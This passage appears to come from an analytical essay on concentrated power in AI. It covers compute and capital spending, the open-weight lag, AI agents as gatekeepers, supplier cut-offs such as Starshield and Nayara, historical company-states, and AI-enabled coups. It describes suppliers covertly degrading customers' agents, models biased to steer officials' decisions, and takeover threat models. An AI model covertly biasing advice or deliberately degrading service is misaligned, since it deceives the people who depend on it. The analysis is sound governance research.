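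This could change within a few years. In an illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Once they held most of the world's compute, they could not keep growing that fast for long unless the world built data centres much faster. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

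The amounts that large companies spend on data centres show how difficult it would be for a newcomer to join them. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the capital spending of the five companies, which is what they spend on buildings and equipment:

| Capital spending, $ billions | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
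| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

Forecast spending for 2026 equals about 2.4% of US output, compared with roughly 1.5% for telecommunications investment at its peak in the late 1990s. Some of the money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The forecasts date from June, and Microsoft's comes from analysts because it does not publish one for the year. xAI and four smaller data-centre companies spent about $38 billion in 2025, a tenth of the five companies' total.

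No company accounts for much more than a quarter of the 2026 total. Spending on this scale keeps newcomers out but also gives customers several very large suppliers to choose from. Wachter and Wachter warn that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in proportion to their spending. If one failed, the others could buy its data centres cheaply and the market would become more concentrated.

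### Models

The best AI models have similar test scores. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis in October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had 55. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each had 53. The best models of these four developers were within five points of each other, and one of the developers was about to publish its model's weights.

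*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

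The gap varies by release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. Its lag had grown to 93 days by December only because 29 days had passed. Epoch AI, which uses its own index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

Open-weight models may be further behind than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones, possibly because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. This raises the model's score without making it equally good at new tasks. If so, the longer estimate better reflects how the models would perform in ordinary work.

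These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. The leading labs have stronger models than the ones they sell, and Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. Suppose a lab had a model of Fable 5.1's quality six months before it released one. Kimi K3.1 Pro would then be about nine months behind what the lab's own researchers could use, though only three months behind what its customers could use. Moonshot may also have better unreleased models, so the gap between the labs' best models could be larger or smaller than the public one. The public gap shows what customers could switch to today, but the private gap matters more for whether a lab could use its own AI to pull ahead in research.

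A customer who loses access to the best closed model can do most office work with a replacement that is three to ten months behind. That replacement may not be good enough for a bank defending itself against attackers who use the newest models. The newsletter Interconnects describes open-weight models as always catching up. Once an open-weight model can do a task, the cost of that task falls dramatically, but the best closed models meanwhile become able to do other valuable tasks. The newsletter counts only four substantial providers of closed models.

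Companies with products of similar quality can also have unequal sales. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Growth this fast shows that buyers will move to a better product. Epoch expects Anthropic and OpenAI to gain a larger share of the industry.

Customers can also have less choice than the number of models suggests. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that competing models may depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. A hospital that uses Claude and keeps Gemini as a backup has two model suppliers, but both models could run in Google's data centres. An open-weight model helps only if the hospital has its own compute or can rent it from a company other than Google.

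### AI agents

AI agents differ from chatbots in that they carry out tasks over many steps, such as finding a flight, paying for it and adding it to the user's calendar. Colville (2026) reports in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for the general public since mid-2026. His article summarises *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Colville believes each company wants to offer the one assistant through which people shop, book holidays, read the news and deal with the government.

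People who search for a toaster online see several shops and choose one, but if they ask an AI agent to buy it, they may see only the receipt. Shops would then have to satisfy the company that owns the agent, which could charge them high commissions or favour those that advertise. Colville also fears that the company could use what it knows about each buyer to charge them as much as possible.

Users may find it difficult to leave an agent that treats them badly. People tend to use whatever comes with their device, and Google and Microsoft can put their agents into Android and Windows. Colville's article lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that the companies' assistants can draw on. These include email, calendars and file storage, so an agent may have information about a user's family, habits and unfinished tasks. A new agent would have to collect this information again unless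 the user could transfer it.

An agent also needs permission to spend money. A company that owns both an agent and a payment service, as Google does, could let its own agent pay instantly and make rival agents ask for approval every time. An agent is also not very useful if shops, airlines and banks block it from their sites. Large platforms could shut out competing agents. Small shops would probably admit the most popular agents first, which would make those agents even more popular.

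No company has won this market yet. Six companies entered it within a few months, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, do not own a major phone or computer operating system. Apple does, but Colville writes that it is still struggling to make its assistant Siri workable, so being on millions of devices is not enough if the product is poor. He agrees that the danger is much smaller as long as users can easily switch agents.

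Software developers can often switch models with little effort. Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day it became available. His existing tool works with any service that uses the same interface as OpenAI's, so he only had to enter a new web address, an access key and the model's name. Developers also had a reason to try the model, because it cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. But Willison was only running a simple test, in which the model draws a pelican on a bicycle. Marciniak notes that a company would need much longer to switch if it had built its data, security checks and staff training around one supplier. A personal agent is also likely to be harder to replace, because its value comes from what it has learned about its user and what it has permission to do.

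### The closest thing to a quasi-monopoly

TSMC comes closest to being a quasi-monopoly today. A company that wants the most advanced chips in large numbers has almost no other supplier, and switching chip designers usually does not help. Nvidia is nearly as hard to replace for smaller cloud companies, though the largest ones have begun to replace it.

TSMC and Nvidia would have trouble enforcing rules on the people who use AI. They could refuse to supply new chips, which would hurt a cloud company over months or years, but the chips already in its data centres would keep working. A cloud company or model developer can cut off a customer the same day. Most customers could currently find another supplier, though moving might take some time. AI agents could change this, because customers may find it hard to move away from an agent that its provider could easily switch off.

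## How can a supplier make customers and governments obey without force?

A supplier can demand something and threaten to withdraw its service from any customer that refuses. Whether the customer obeys depends mostly on how badly it needs the service, which a simple rule can illustrate. Let D be the cost of doing what the supplier demands, p the chance that the supplier cuts the customer off if it refuses, and L the loss it would then suffer. A customer that cares only about its expected costs obeys if

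D < p × L

Suppose an AI supplier threatens to cut off a delivery company unless it meets a demand. The company plans all its routes with the supplier's service, would lose $40 million without it, and sees a 50% chance that the supplier will carry out the threat. It will therefore accept any demand that costs less than $20 million. If it keeps a substitute ready that would reduce the loss to $2 million, it will refuse any demand that costs more than $1 million.

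A supplier's hold over a customer depends on how hard the supplier is to replace. Market share matters indirectly, because a dominant firm's customers tend to have fewer alternatives. But a supplier with 90% of the market has little hold over customers who can switch in an afternoon, and one with 20% can have a great deal over a customer that has built its business around it. A company that wants to protect itself can assess its dependence by estimating how long it would take to replace its supplier and what it would lose in the meantime.

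The rule holds only if the supplier never cuts off an obedient customer. If there is a 20% chance that it will cut the delivery company off anyway, obeying lowers the risk by only 30 percentage points, from 50% to 20%, and the limit falls to 0.3 × $40 million, or $12 million. The threat also has to be believable. A supplier that cuts off a customer loses that customer's fees and alarms the others, who may start looking for substitutes. But a supplier with thousands of customers loses little by cutting off one, and the rest may become more obedient after seeing this.

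### Denying access to people, firms and countries

Carvalho expects this kind of threat to become powerful once businesses cannot compete without AI. The companies that own the leading models could then coerce people and organisations they dislike by denying them access. He thinks American AI companies could do the same to whole countries, and compares withdrawing artificial labour from a foreign economy to a union strike. Poor countries would have little to bargain with except resources such as rare minerals. Rich allies of the United States would have even more to lose, because they might also need American AI to defend themselves against new weapons and cyberattacks.

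A company that goes on strike also loses money. If it stopped serving Germany, it would lose all its German revenue, and every other government would have a reason to find a substitute before the company cut it off too. German customers would move to competitors, unless those competitors joined the strike by choice or on a government's orders. A country with enough compute of its own could also run an open-weight model, so a strike today would probably cause months of disruption and somewhat worse AI, but not an economic collapse.

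Carvalho describes how AI companies could also gain influence over governments without threatening them. If AI replaces many workers, income tax revenue will fall just as more people need welfare payments. The government would have to raise much more of its money from AI companies and their owners. Carvalho expects the two sides to strike a deal that gives the companies considerable power over what the government pays for.

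A supplier could also secretly make the service worse for one customer. Carvalho warns that victims could find it hard to prove that someone had handicapped or misdirected their AI agents. Suppose an agent normally completes 90% of its tasks correctly and the supplier lowers this to 85%. By the usual statistical standards, the customer would need to check about 700 tasks from before the change and 700 from after to have a good chance of distinguishing the drop from bad luck. Even then, the supplier could blame a software update, heavy traffic or harder tasks. A better test would be to send the same tasks at the same time from two accounts, one of which the supplier cannot connect with the customer. This works for standard tasks, but if the tasks involve the customer's own contracts and correspondence, the supplier can tell who sent them.

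A customer that does not know it is being punished has no reason to change its behaviour, so secretly degrading its service is better suited to weakening a competitor or a critic than to making anyone obey. A supplier that wants obedience has to let the customer guess why its service got worse while remaining able to deny the reason.

### Steering customers through advice

The compliance rule depends on what the customer believes, and customers increasingly ask AI for advice. If the delivery company uses its supplier's model to estimate the cost of switching, and the estimate is $40 million when the true cost is $2 million, the company will again accept demands of up to $20 million because it does not know it has a good substitute.

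In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, Apex AI supplies a government council with systems that draft most of its proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information reaches the other members. Citizens who want a second opinion ask their personal AI advisers, but most of these run on models from Apex or the company it wants to merge with, and they argue persuasively for the merger. Less advanced models cannot detect the bias. With this much influence, Apex's executives do not need to seize the council outright, though they could.

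Small biases in an AI's advice could be enough because a supplier can repeat them so often. Imagine that a thousand officials each make 50 decisions a year that affect their AI supplier, and that biased advice changes 2% of those decisions in the supplier's favor. The supplier would gain a thousand decisions a year, but an average of only one from each official, so none of them would have much reason to be suspicious.

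The known examples of biased models are cruder. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) describes how DeepSeek's models, which Chinese government services already use, censor discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the persecution of Uyghurs and the status of Taiwan, in line with Chinese regulations. The paper also reports that the reasoning logs of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. These examples show that it is technically easy to bias a model in favour of a state or the model's owner. They don't show that the bias changed anyone's decision, and people noticed it quickly in both cases. A bias in favour of one cloud contract over another would attract less attention than a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square.

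Customers can protect themselves by asking another developer's model, unless both developers want the same answer, as they might on whether AI companies should pay more tax.

### Four cases, and whose rules they enforced

Suppliers have already cut off or restricted customers for political reasons. Some acted on their own rules and others on a government's.

The most serious case concerns SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, whose Starlink network provides internet access to Ukrainian forces at the front. In September 2022 Ukraine asked for coverage as far as the Crimean port of Sevastopol so that it could attack the Russian fleet with drones. Musk refused, citing his own judgement, and the attack could not go ahead as planned. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

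It is much less clear who made the decision in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’*, reports that Starshield, the military version of the network, began to fail on moving vehicles and drones overnight into 14 October, without warning to Ukraine's armed forces. The speed at which terminals lost their connection ranged from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and the unit. Ukraine's interceptor drones lost theirs above 161 km/h, while the Russian jet-powered drones they chase fly at about 400 km/h. One commander said the speed cap had halted his unit's strikes with Hornet drones.

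Musk and the US government gave conflicting accounts of who had the authority to limit Starshield. Musk wrote that the government owned and controlled it, and that the military and ultimately the president decided any limits. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A longer excerpt in Ya Libnan's *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine* (2026) adds that the officials did not specify who made the decision or who was responsible for carrying it out. h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) reports that the White House spoke of a "technical malfunction" and that a senior official denied that Trump had requested the limits. On 20 October, defence secretary Pete Hegseth said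 that Washington had given no such order and that the provider's terms of service entitled it to make these decisions, according to a Ukrainian summary, h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026).

Trump claimed that the limits had ended, but Ukrainian defence officials contradicted him (Euronews, *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims*, 2026). Ukraine confirmed on 24 October that it had regained normal service after more than a week (Cirrone, *Ukraine regains critical Starlink service after restrictions disrupt drone operations*, 2026). In November, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said a 161 km/h limit had returned in the Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. SpaceX denied introducing new restrictions or changing anything (The Straits Times, *Ukraine's Zelenskiy escalates criticism of SpaceX over speed caps*,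 2026). Zelenskyy was still complaining about the limits on 24 November (The New Voice of Ukraine, *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*).

The October cap coincided with American pressure on Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. The timing does not prove that the cap was meant to add to that pressure, but if it was, a government used a supplier's service to coerce an ally. Ukraine tried a version of the two-account test by driving vehicles with Starshield terminals into other European countries, where the terminals worked normally at speed. This is good evidence against a general fault in the terminals, but not evidence of who set the limit or why. Ukraine's bargaining position is weak because its Starshield contract is with the US government and expires in 2027. Kyiv is urgently seeking talks on a new one, according to The Straits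 Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026).

The rule enforced against Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, clearly came from a government. The European Union sanctioned Nayara in July 2025. Microsoft suspended the refiner's email and other services within days, then restored them about a week later, after Nayara had sued in Delhi. The German software company SAP also blocked technical support for Nayara that month and kept it blocked. On 21 September 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered SAP's Indian subsidiary to restore the service immediately, Jha reports in *EU sanctions cannot override contracts*. The court found a breach of contract only prima facie, meaning on a first view of the evidence, according to Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026). The order is also interim, as Business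 Today's *Nayara Energy gets interim court relief* (2026) notes, so SAP could still win.

Nayara's case shows that a court can overrule a supplier, but in SAP's case this took fourteen months. A company can often keep using installed software for a while without technical support, but it could not wait fourteen months to regain access to an AI model that runs in the supplier's data centre.

Microsoft enforced its own rule in September 2025, when it disabled some cloud-storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and said its terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services, and the Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon.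 If it did, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but did not stop the surveillance, because the unit could use another supplier.

Anthropic also made its own rule in September 2025, when it stopped selling to any company more than half owned by firms from countries where it does not offer its models, including China, wherever the company operated. Anthropic argued that the Chinese government could force such companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that the companies could use Anthropic's models to develop competing ones. The ban supported American policy towards China, but it also protected Anthropic's business. The affected companies could satisfy the rule only by changing owners, though they could switch to other developers' models.

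No supplier in these cases, except possibly Starshield's, used the cut-off to obtain something unrelated to its service. The cases are good evidence that suppliers can and will deny access, sometimes for a state, but weaker evidence that an AI company would use this power to make customers obey it in general.

### Why governments may give way

Singh and Reuel's paper, presented at a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society, examines the power that AI companies and states have over each other. They define this power as the ability to influence, constrain or enable what the other side does. They distinguish four dynamics and give one case for each:

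| Dynamic | Case |
|---|---|
| A company weakens a state | Foreign groups used Meta's social networks to influence American elections, and Russians used them to get around state-controlled media |
| A state weakens a company | The European Union requires audits and risk assessments of large platforms, and can fine them up to 6% of annual turnover |
| A company strengthens a state | DeepSeek follows China's censorship rules, and Chinese surveillance systems use its technology |
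| A state strengthens a company | The Trump administration removed AI regulations and promoted Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres |

None of the four companies or governments denied anyone access to AI, so the cases offer little direct evidence about that threat. In the American half of the Meta case, outsiders exploited the company's platforms, and Singh and Reuel acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a company undermines a state deliberately. Their framework also covers only one state and one company at a time, while the Starshield dispute involves two states. SpaceX's network strengthens the United States and gives it leverage over Ukraine, which depends on the network.

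The framework is more useful as a reminder that either side can threaten the other. A company can warn that it will move to another country if regulation becomes too strict. Singh and Reuel give the example of Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7% of output in 2024, so the country's prosperity depends on decisions by global companies. But a state can also deny a company electricity, chips or access to public computing facilities. Each side has its own p and L in the compliance rule, and a company whose data centres are all in one country may have more to lose than that country's government does.

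In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, a 2025 law article, Cohen describes how a government may become lenient before anyone threatens it. States rely on large technology companies for surveillance and for ordinary things such as office software and cloud storage. She argues that this reliance leads to private bargaining and weak enforcement. For example, a tax authority that keeps its records on a company's servers has a practical reason to settle a dispute with that company quietly, because its officials can foresee the harm a quarrel might do, even if the company makes no threat.

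Cohen calls the companies' power infrastructural because so many other activities depend on their systems. The owners of American railways in the late nineteenth century also controlled infrastructure, and could ruin a farmer by refusing to carry his grain. Unlike those owners, technology companies collect detailed data about their users and can reprogram their services at any time, for a single user or, in many cases, for users around the world. AI agents would add to both abilities, since agents need access to their users' affairs and act on their behalf.

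Cohen is particularly concerned that this power often belongs to one person. Many technology companies have two classes of shares, one of which carries extra votes. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else owns 90% in shares with one vote each. The founder has 100 votes for every 90 of theirs, and so controls the company. The other shareholders cannot remove him, and in the United States he generally does not have to pay the company's fines himself. Cohen calls such founders technology oligarchs, people who use extreme wealth to gain and protect lasting personal advantages. A threat from a company like this may be more believable, since the founder can carry it out even if it costs the shareholders money.

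Cohen describes her account as speculative. It fits some AI developers better than others; when she wrote, for example, an independent board controlled OpenAI. She may also underestimate governments. The European Union is a large customer of American technology companies and regulates them anyway, though Cohen would probably reply that the companies often obey such rules only on paper. She does note one obvious limit on the oligarchs' power, their lack of standing armies.

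### When is a refusal coercion?

But suppliers refuse customers all the time, and often should. A bank closes a fraudster's account, and an AI developer ought to cut off someone trying to make a biological weapon. A company may also refuse to help a government do something the company considers wrong, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The law usually lets companies choose their customers, although competition law sometimes requires a dominant company to supply a customer it wants to refuse. A general duty to serve everyone would protect customers from coercion, but it would also require suppliers to serve the fraudster and the weapon-maker.

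Safety rules and coercion differ most clearly in what the supplier tries to control. A safety rule restricts what customers do with the service, such as "do not use our model to write malware". A supplier coerces a customer when it uses the service to control something else, for example by threatening to cut off access unless the customer drops a lawsuit. By this standard, Microsoft enforced a safety rule against the Israeli unit, because the rule concerned what the unit kept on Microsoft's own servers. Anthropic's ownership ban and the sanctions on Nayara fit neither category, because they excluded customers for who owned them. Such exclusion can do just as much damage, but it does not give the customer an order to obey.

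The Starshield cap is harder to classify. It could count as a restriction on how Ukraine used the service if it was meant to stop the refinery attacks and the attacking drones used Starshield. But it also disabled interceptors that protect Ukrainian cities from Russian drones, and a restriction on one use would normally leave other uses unaffected, as Microsoft's did.

A supplier can also use a genuine safety rule as a pretext for punishing a critic. Suppose a hundred customers break the same vague rule against "harmful content", and the supplier suspends only the one that has just testified against it in parliament. The rule is reasonable and the customer did break it. Only a comparison with the other 99 would reveal the motive, and the supplier holds the records needed to make that comparison.

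Marciniak considers the risk to people's rights greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. A company can't do much to make its service less important without making the product worse. But it can publish its rules, give reasons for a suspension and accept an independent review without serving anyone it considers dangerous. It may have to leave out some details, since an exact account of how it caught one attacker would help the next.

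A supplier may have to cut off a dangerous customer at once and leave any review until afterwards, so the speed of the review matters a great deal. Suppose the delivery company would lose its $40 million evenly over a year. If an independent body could reverse a wrongful suspension within a week, the company would lose only about $770,000, and at a 50% risk it would refuse any demand above $385,000. Such a review would protect it better than the substitute did. A review that took fourteen months would come too late to prevent any of the loss.

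## When have private companies ruled by force before?

Some companies in the past had armies, unlike today's technology oligarchs. From the early seventeenth century, European rulers chartered trading companies that could also collect taxes, try criminals, mint money and wage war. Phillips and Sharman (2020) call them company-states in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*. Merchants and investors owned these companies, whose overriding aim was profit. The largest, the English East India Company, eventually ruled about a fifth of the world's population.

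### How a trading company conquered India

The East India Company began in 1600 with a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For a century and a half it was mainly a trader with armed ships and some fortified posts. The Mughal emperor commanded hundreds of thousands of cavalry, so the Company had to bargain with him for its privileges. In the eighteenth century his empire broke up, and the states that succeeded it fought one another for tax revenue. In 1757, at Plassey, about 3,000 Company troops beat the ruler of Bengal, who had an army of some 50,000. One of his commanders had secretly agreed with the Company to hold back. After the Company won again in 1764, the emperor granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. His decree of 12 August 1765 made this a "free gift", according to *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative*.

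The Company could now pay a standing army out of taxes, and use the army to conquer land that yielded more tax. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) puts the Company's Indian revenue at £3 million in 1764, £8 million in 1800 and £21 million in 1853. By then the remaining Indian states together collected £13 million.

Those states had also tried to turn revenue into military power, but most shrank as they fought. They often paid their commanders with land or the right to collect taxes, so each war left less money for the next. The Company had better land, since Bengal yielded about £52 of revenue per square mile in 1795, compared with £14 in Mysore a few years later. It also paid its soldiers regularly, and later gave many pensions or land when they retired.

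Rich land alone was not enough, as Roy points out, because earlier rulers of Bengal had held the same land and lost it. The Company also changed its relationship with the zamindars, local magnates who collected taxes and had some power to police the countryside. From 1793 it gave them secure titles to their estates, which they could sell and defend in court, in return for a high tax fixed forever. In *The Permanent Settlement and the Emergence of a British State*, Roy (2023) interprets this as a bargain that gave the Company the stable income it needed for a permanent army. Most Indian rulers relied on local chiefs to supply troops, but the Company could not trust them to do so.

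Historians disagree about how large this army became. The National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* gives 250,000 men by the early nineteenth century, while Roy counts 153,000 in 1808 and 130,000 in 1832. Roy's later figure looks low, because Peers's *Between Mars and Mammon* puts the Bengal army, one of the Company's three, at about 115,000 in the mid-1830s. By Roy's count, the Company's army became larger than Britain's own, as popular histories often say it was, only after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain had more than 200,000 regular soldiers in 1808 but kept only about 100,000 after the wars ended.

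The Company used these troops to control its subjects as well as to fight other states. Peers shows that it scattered them across India in small garrisons, where they could watch the local population, put down resistance and help collect taxes from unwilling peasants. The army had first claim on this revenue.

The British state took control of the Company gradually. It had a financial reason to be lenient, since at one time a tenth of its revenue came from customs duties on the Company's imports. But the costs of war, a famine in Bengal and a credit crisis brought the Company close to bankruptcy. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate its government in India. An act in 1784 put that government under a board of ministers. Acts in 1813 and 1833 ended the Company's trading monopolies, and by then it collected taxes and kept an army but did little trading.

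The East India Company's rule ended because it lost control of its soldiers. About seven in eight men in the Bengal army were Indian, and in 1844 the governor-general, Henry Hardinge, wrote that British power rested "exclusively on the fidelity of this native army". Much of that army mutinied in 1857. Britain suppressed the uprising, and the Crown took over the government of India in 1858, 85 years after Parliament's first serious attempt to regulate the Company.

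The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, used force to protect a monopoly. In 1621 it attacked the nutmeg-rich Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, and wiped out nearly the entire population, according to the World History Encyclopedia. In the seventeenth century it had the most powerful navy between East Africa and the Americas. But for most of the eighteenth century, governing its territories cost more than its trade brought in, and it was bankrupt by 1800.

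### Why rulers gave these powers away and took them back

Phillips and Sharman attribute the rise of company-states to the weakness of the states that chartered them. Early modern rulers wanted the wealth that Spain was getting from the Americas, but they had few officials and little money, and even England had no permanent public debt until 1694. A charter let rulers expand overseas with other people's capital. It gave investors a monopoly as a reward for taking the risk, and the right to use force to defend it.

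These companies then did better than their competitors, partly because company-states had their own ships and soldiers to protect their trade and use against rivals. Unarmed merchants had to pay someone else for protection. Company-states also had permanent capital, so they could lose a ship and send another. Older merchant partnerships raised money for one voyage at a time, so a single shipwreck could ruin the investors.

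Company-states were also relatively good at managing employees overseas. The English company let its staff trade on their own account, which gave them a stake in its success. The Hudson's Bay Company, which ruled much of what is now Canada, paid bonuses, searched supply ships and intercepted private letters. Portugal ran its Asian empire directly, through officials who served three-year terms and had no share in the profits. Many of them diverted the king's revenue to themselves.

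The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal tried to copy the company-state but would not give up control. French kings promised investors a monopoly, secure capital and control of management, but soon broke every promise. Their companies' shares were so unattractive that nobles could buy them to pay off fines. A ruler who wanted a successful company-state therefore had to let it become powerful enough to be hard to control.

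Rule by chartered companies began to break down in the late eighteenth century for two reasons, according to Phillips and Sharman. The companies could run ports and shipping routes at a profit, but large territories needed armies, courts and administrators, which eventually cost more than the territories earned. European states also learned to do the companies' work themselves. They recruited salaried officials by examination and suppressed piracy with their own navies, so merchants no longer needed private fleets. In the late nineteenth century, several governments chartered new company-states in Africa and the Pacific, some with wording copied from the old charters. Most of these collapsed within a few years, and the others survived but failed to make money.

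This explanation fits the cases well, but only a handful of company-states succeeded, and luck also played a part. If the Mughal Empire had stayed strong for another century, the English company might have remained a trader with some guards.

### Private force inside a working state

Companies have also used force at home, though with less independence. In American company towns of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, one firm could be the employer, landlord and only shopkeeper. A miner who went on strike could lose his wages, his house and his credit at the shop within days. A company town therefore made L, the loss from disobedience in the compliance rule, very large for people who had little to begin with.

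Some of these firms had their own police. From the 1860s Pennsylvania let railway, coal and iron companies employ officers with full police powers, and charged a dollar for each commission. Other firms hired guards from the Pinkerton detective agency. In July 1892 the Carnegie Steel Company sent for 300 Pinkerton men to retake its mill at Homestead, Pennsylvania, from striking workers. The strikers fought them for a day and forced them to surrender, and at least ten people died. The company was able to reopen the mill with new workers only because the governor then sent about 8,500 militiamen to secure it.

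The state could also turn against a company. A maker of railway carriages owned the whole town of Pullman, near Chicago, and during a recession it cut wages by about a quarter but kept rents the same. Federal troops helped to break the strike that followed in 1894, but four years later the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the town because its charter allowed it to build carriages, not to run a town. In 1931, Pennsylvania's governor cancelled the commissions of the coal and iron police. Private force had lasted for decades in these places because politicians allowed it, and it shrank when they stopped allowing it.

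The Russian company Wagner is a recent example of an armed company turning on its sponsor. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Kremlin contracts, built it into a force that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. In the Central African Republic it protected a weak government and gained access to gold and diamonds, much as a company-state might have. The American government estimated that Wagner had about 50,000 fighters in Ukraine in the winter of 2022–23, including 40,000 convicts. Wagner could recruit convicts because President Vladimir Putin was willing to pardon those who survived six months at the front.

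In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it, which would have ended Prigozhin's control. He mutinied on 23 June. His men occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost unopposed, and a column of several thousand came within about 200 km of Moscow. But no significant part of the regular army joined him, and he called the column back after a day. Putin then disclosed that the state had paid Wagner more than 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, over the previous year. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later, and the government took over most of what remained of his force.

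Wagner's mutiny showed that a private army can embarrass a powerful state, at least when the state's troops are busy elsewhere. But Wagner could not survive long without the state's money, weapons and pardons.

### What an AI company would have, and what it would lack

An AI company could afford an army. Amazon's forecast capital spending for 2026 is roughly twice what Britain spends on defence in a year. Like a company-state, an AI company also has permanent capital and can keep going after an expensive failure.

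No AI company has a charter giving it the legal right to tax or wage war, and a large private army would be illegal in almost any country where an AI company is based. A government could still delegate such powers if it needed something that only the company could provide. Early modern rulers delegated them to companies because they could not project power across oceans themselves, and a government that could not build advanced AI might do the same.

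AI companies also lack the protection that distance gave the East India Company. A letter from London to Calcutta took about half a year, so the Company's men in India often acted before anyone at home could object. Peers describes how Lord Amherst arrived as governor-general in the 1820s with instructions to save money, but officers and officials in India pushed him into a war with Burma. A modern government can telephone an AI company's chief executive and have police at its data centres within hours. However, secrecy and speed might give an AI company some of the same protection, if officials could not understand what its systems were doing or if the systems acted faster than a ministry could.

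Company-states mostly ruled people outside Europe, who had no vote in the country that issued the charter. The Hudson's Bay Company's charter allowed it to make war on indigenous peoples, but it needed permission to fight European powers. The nearest equivalent would be an AI company that dictates terms to a poor country with a failing government while its own government approves or does not intervene. Inside a strong state, the Homestead strike is a closer precedent, and the company would coerce people mostly through courts and police.

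Soldiers are the hardest requirement to meet. The Company needed well over 100,000 men and Wagner needed tens of thousands, and their owners' power depended on whether those men obeyed. An AI company has engineers, who would probably fight poorly and could resign. This obstacle would matter much less if machines could replace soldiers.

A company that only wanted profit would have little reason to rule people by force. The company-states made their money from ports and trade routes, not from governing people. An AI supplier that can switch off a customer's service already controls something like a port, and it doesn't need an army. Ruling people would appeal mainly to an owner who wanted power for its own sake and could make the other shareholders pay for it.

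If such a company did arise, a government takeover might not free the people the company controlled. When the Crown took over from the Company in 1858, it kept the Company's army. It reorganised the regiments, recruited more heavily from groups it considered loyal, and used the new Indian Army to help rule India for almost ninety more years.

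## Could AI let a few people command armed force without soldiers?

Rulers have always needed many people to obey them, including soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to produce what the army and the government use. Big technical projects need many people too. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly or change sides, as the East India Company's soldiers did in 1857. Even a dictator therefore has to keep enough of them content or afraid.

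Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if machines did the work of soldiers and officials, a small group or even one person could take over a country, including an established democracy, without persuading anyone else to help. They are describing AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots as capable as human soldiers.

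### How a minority can take over a country

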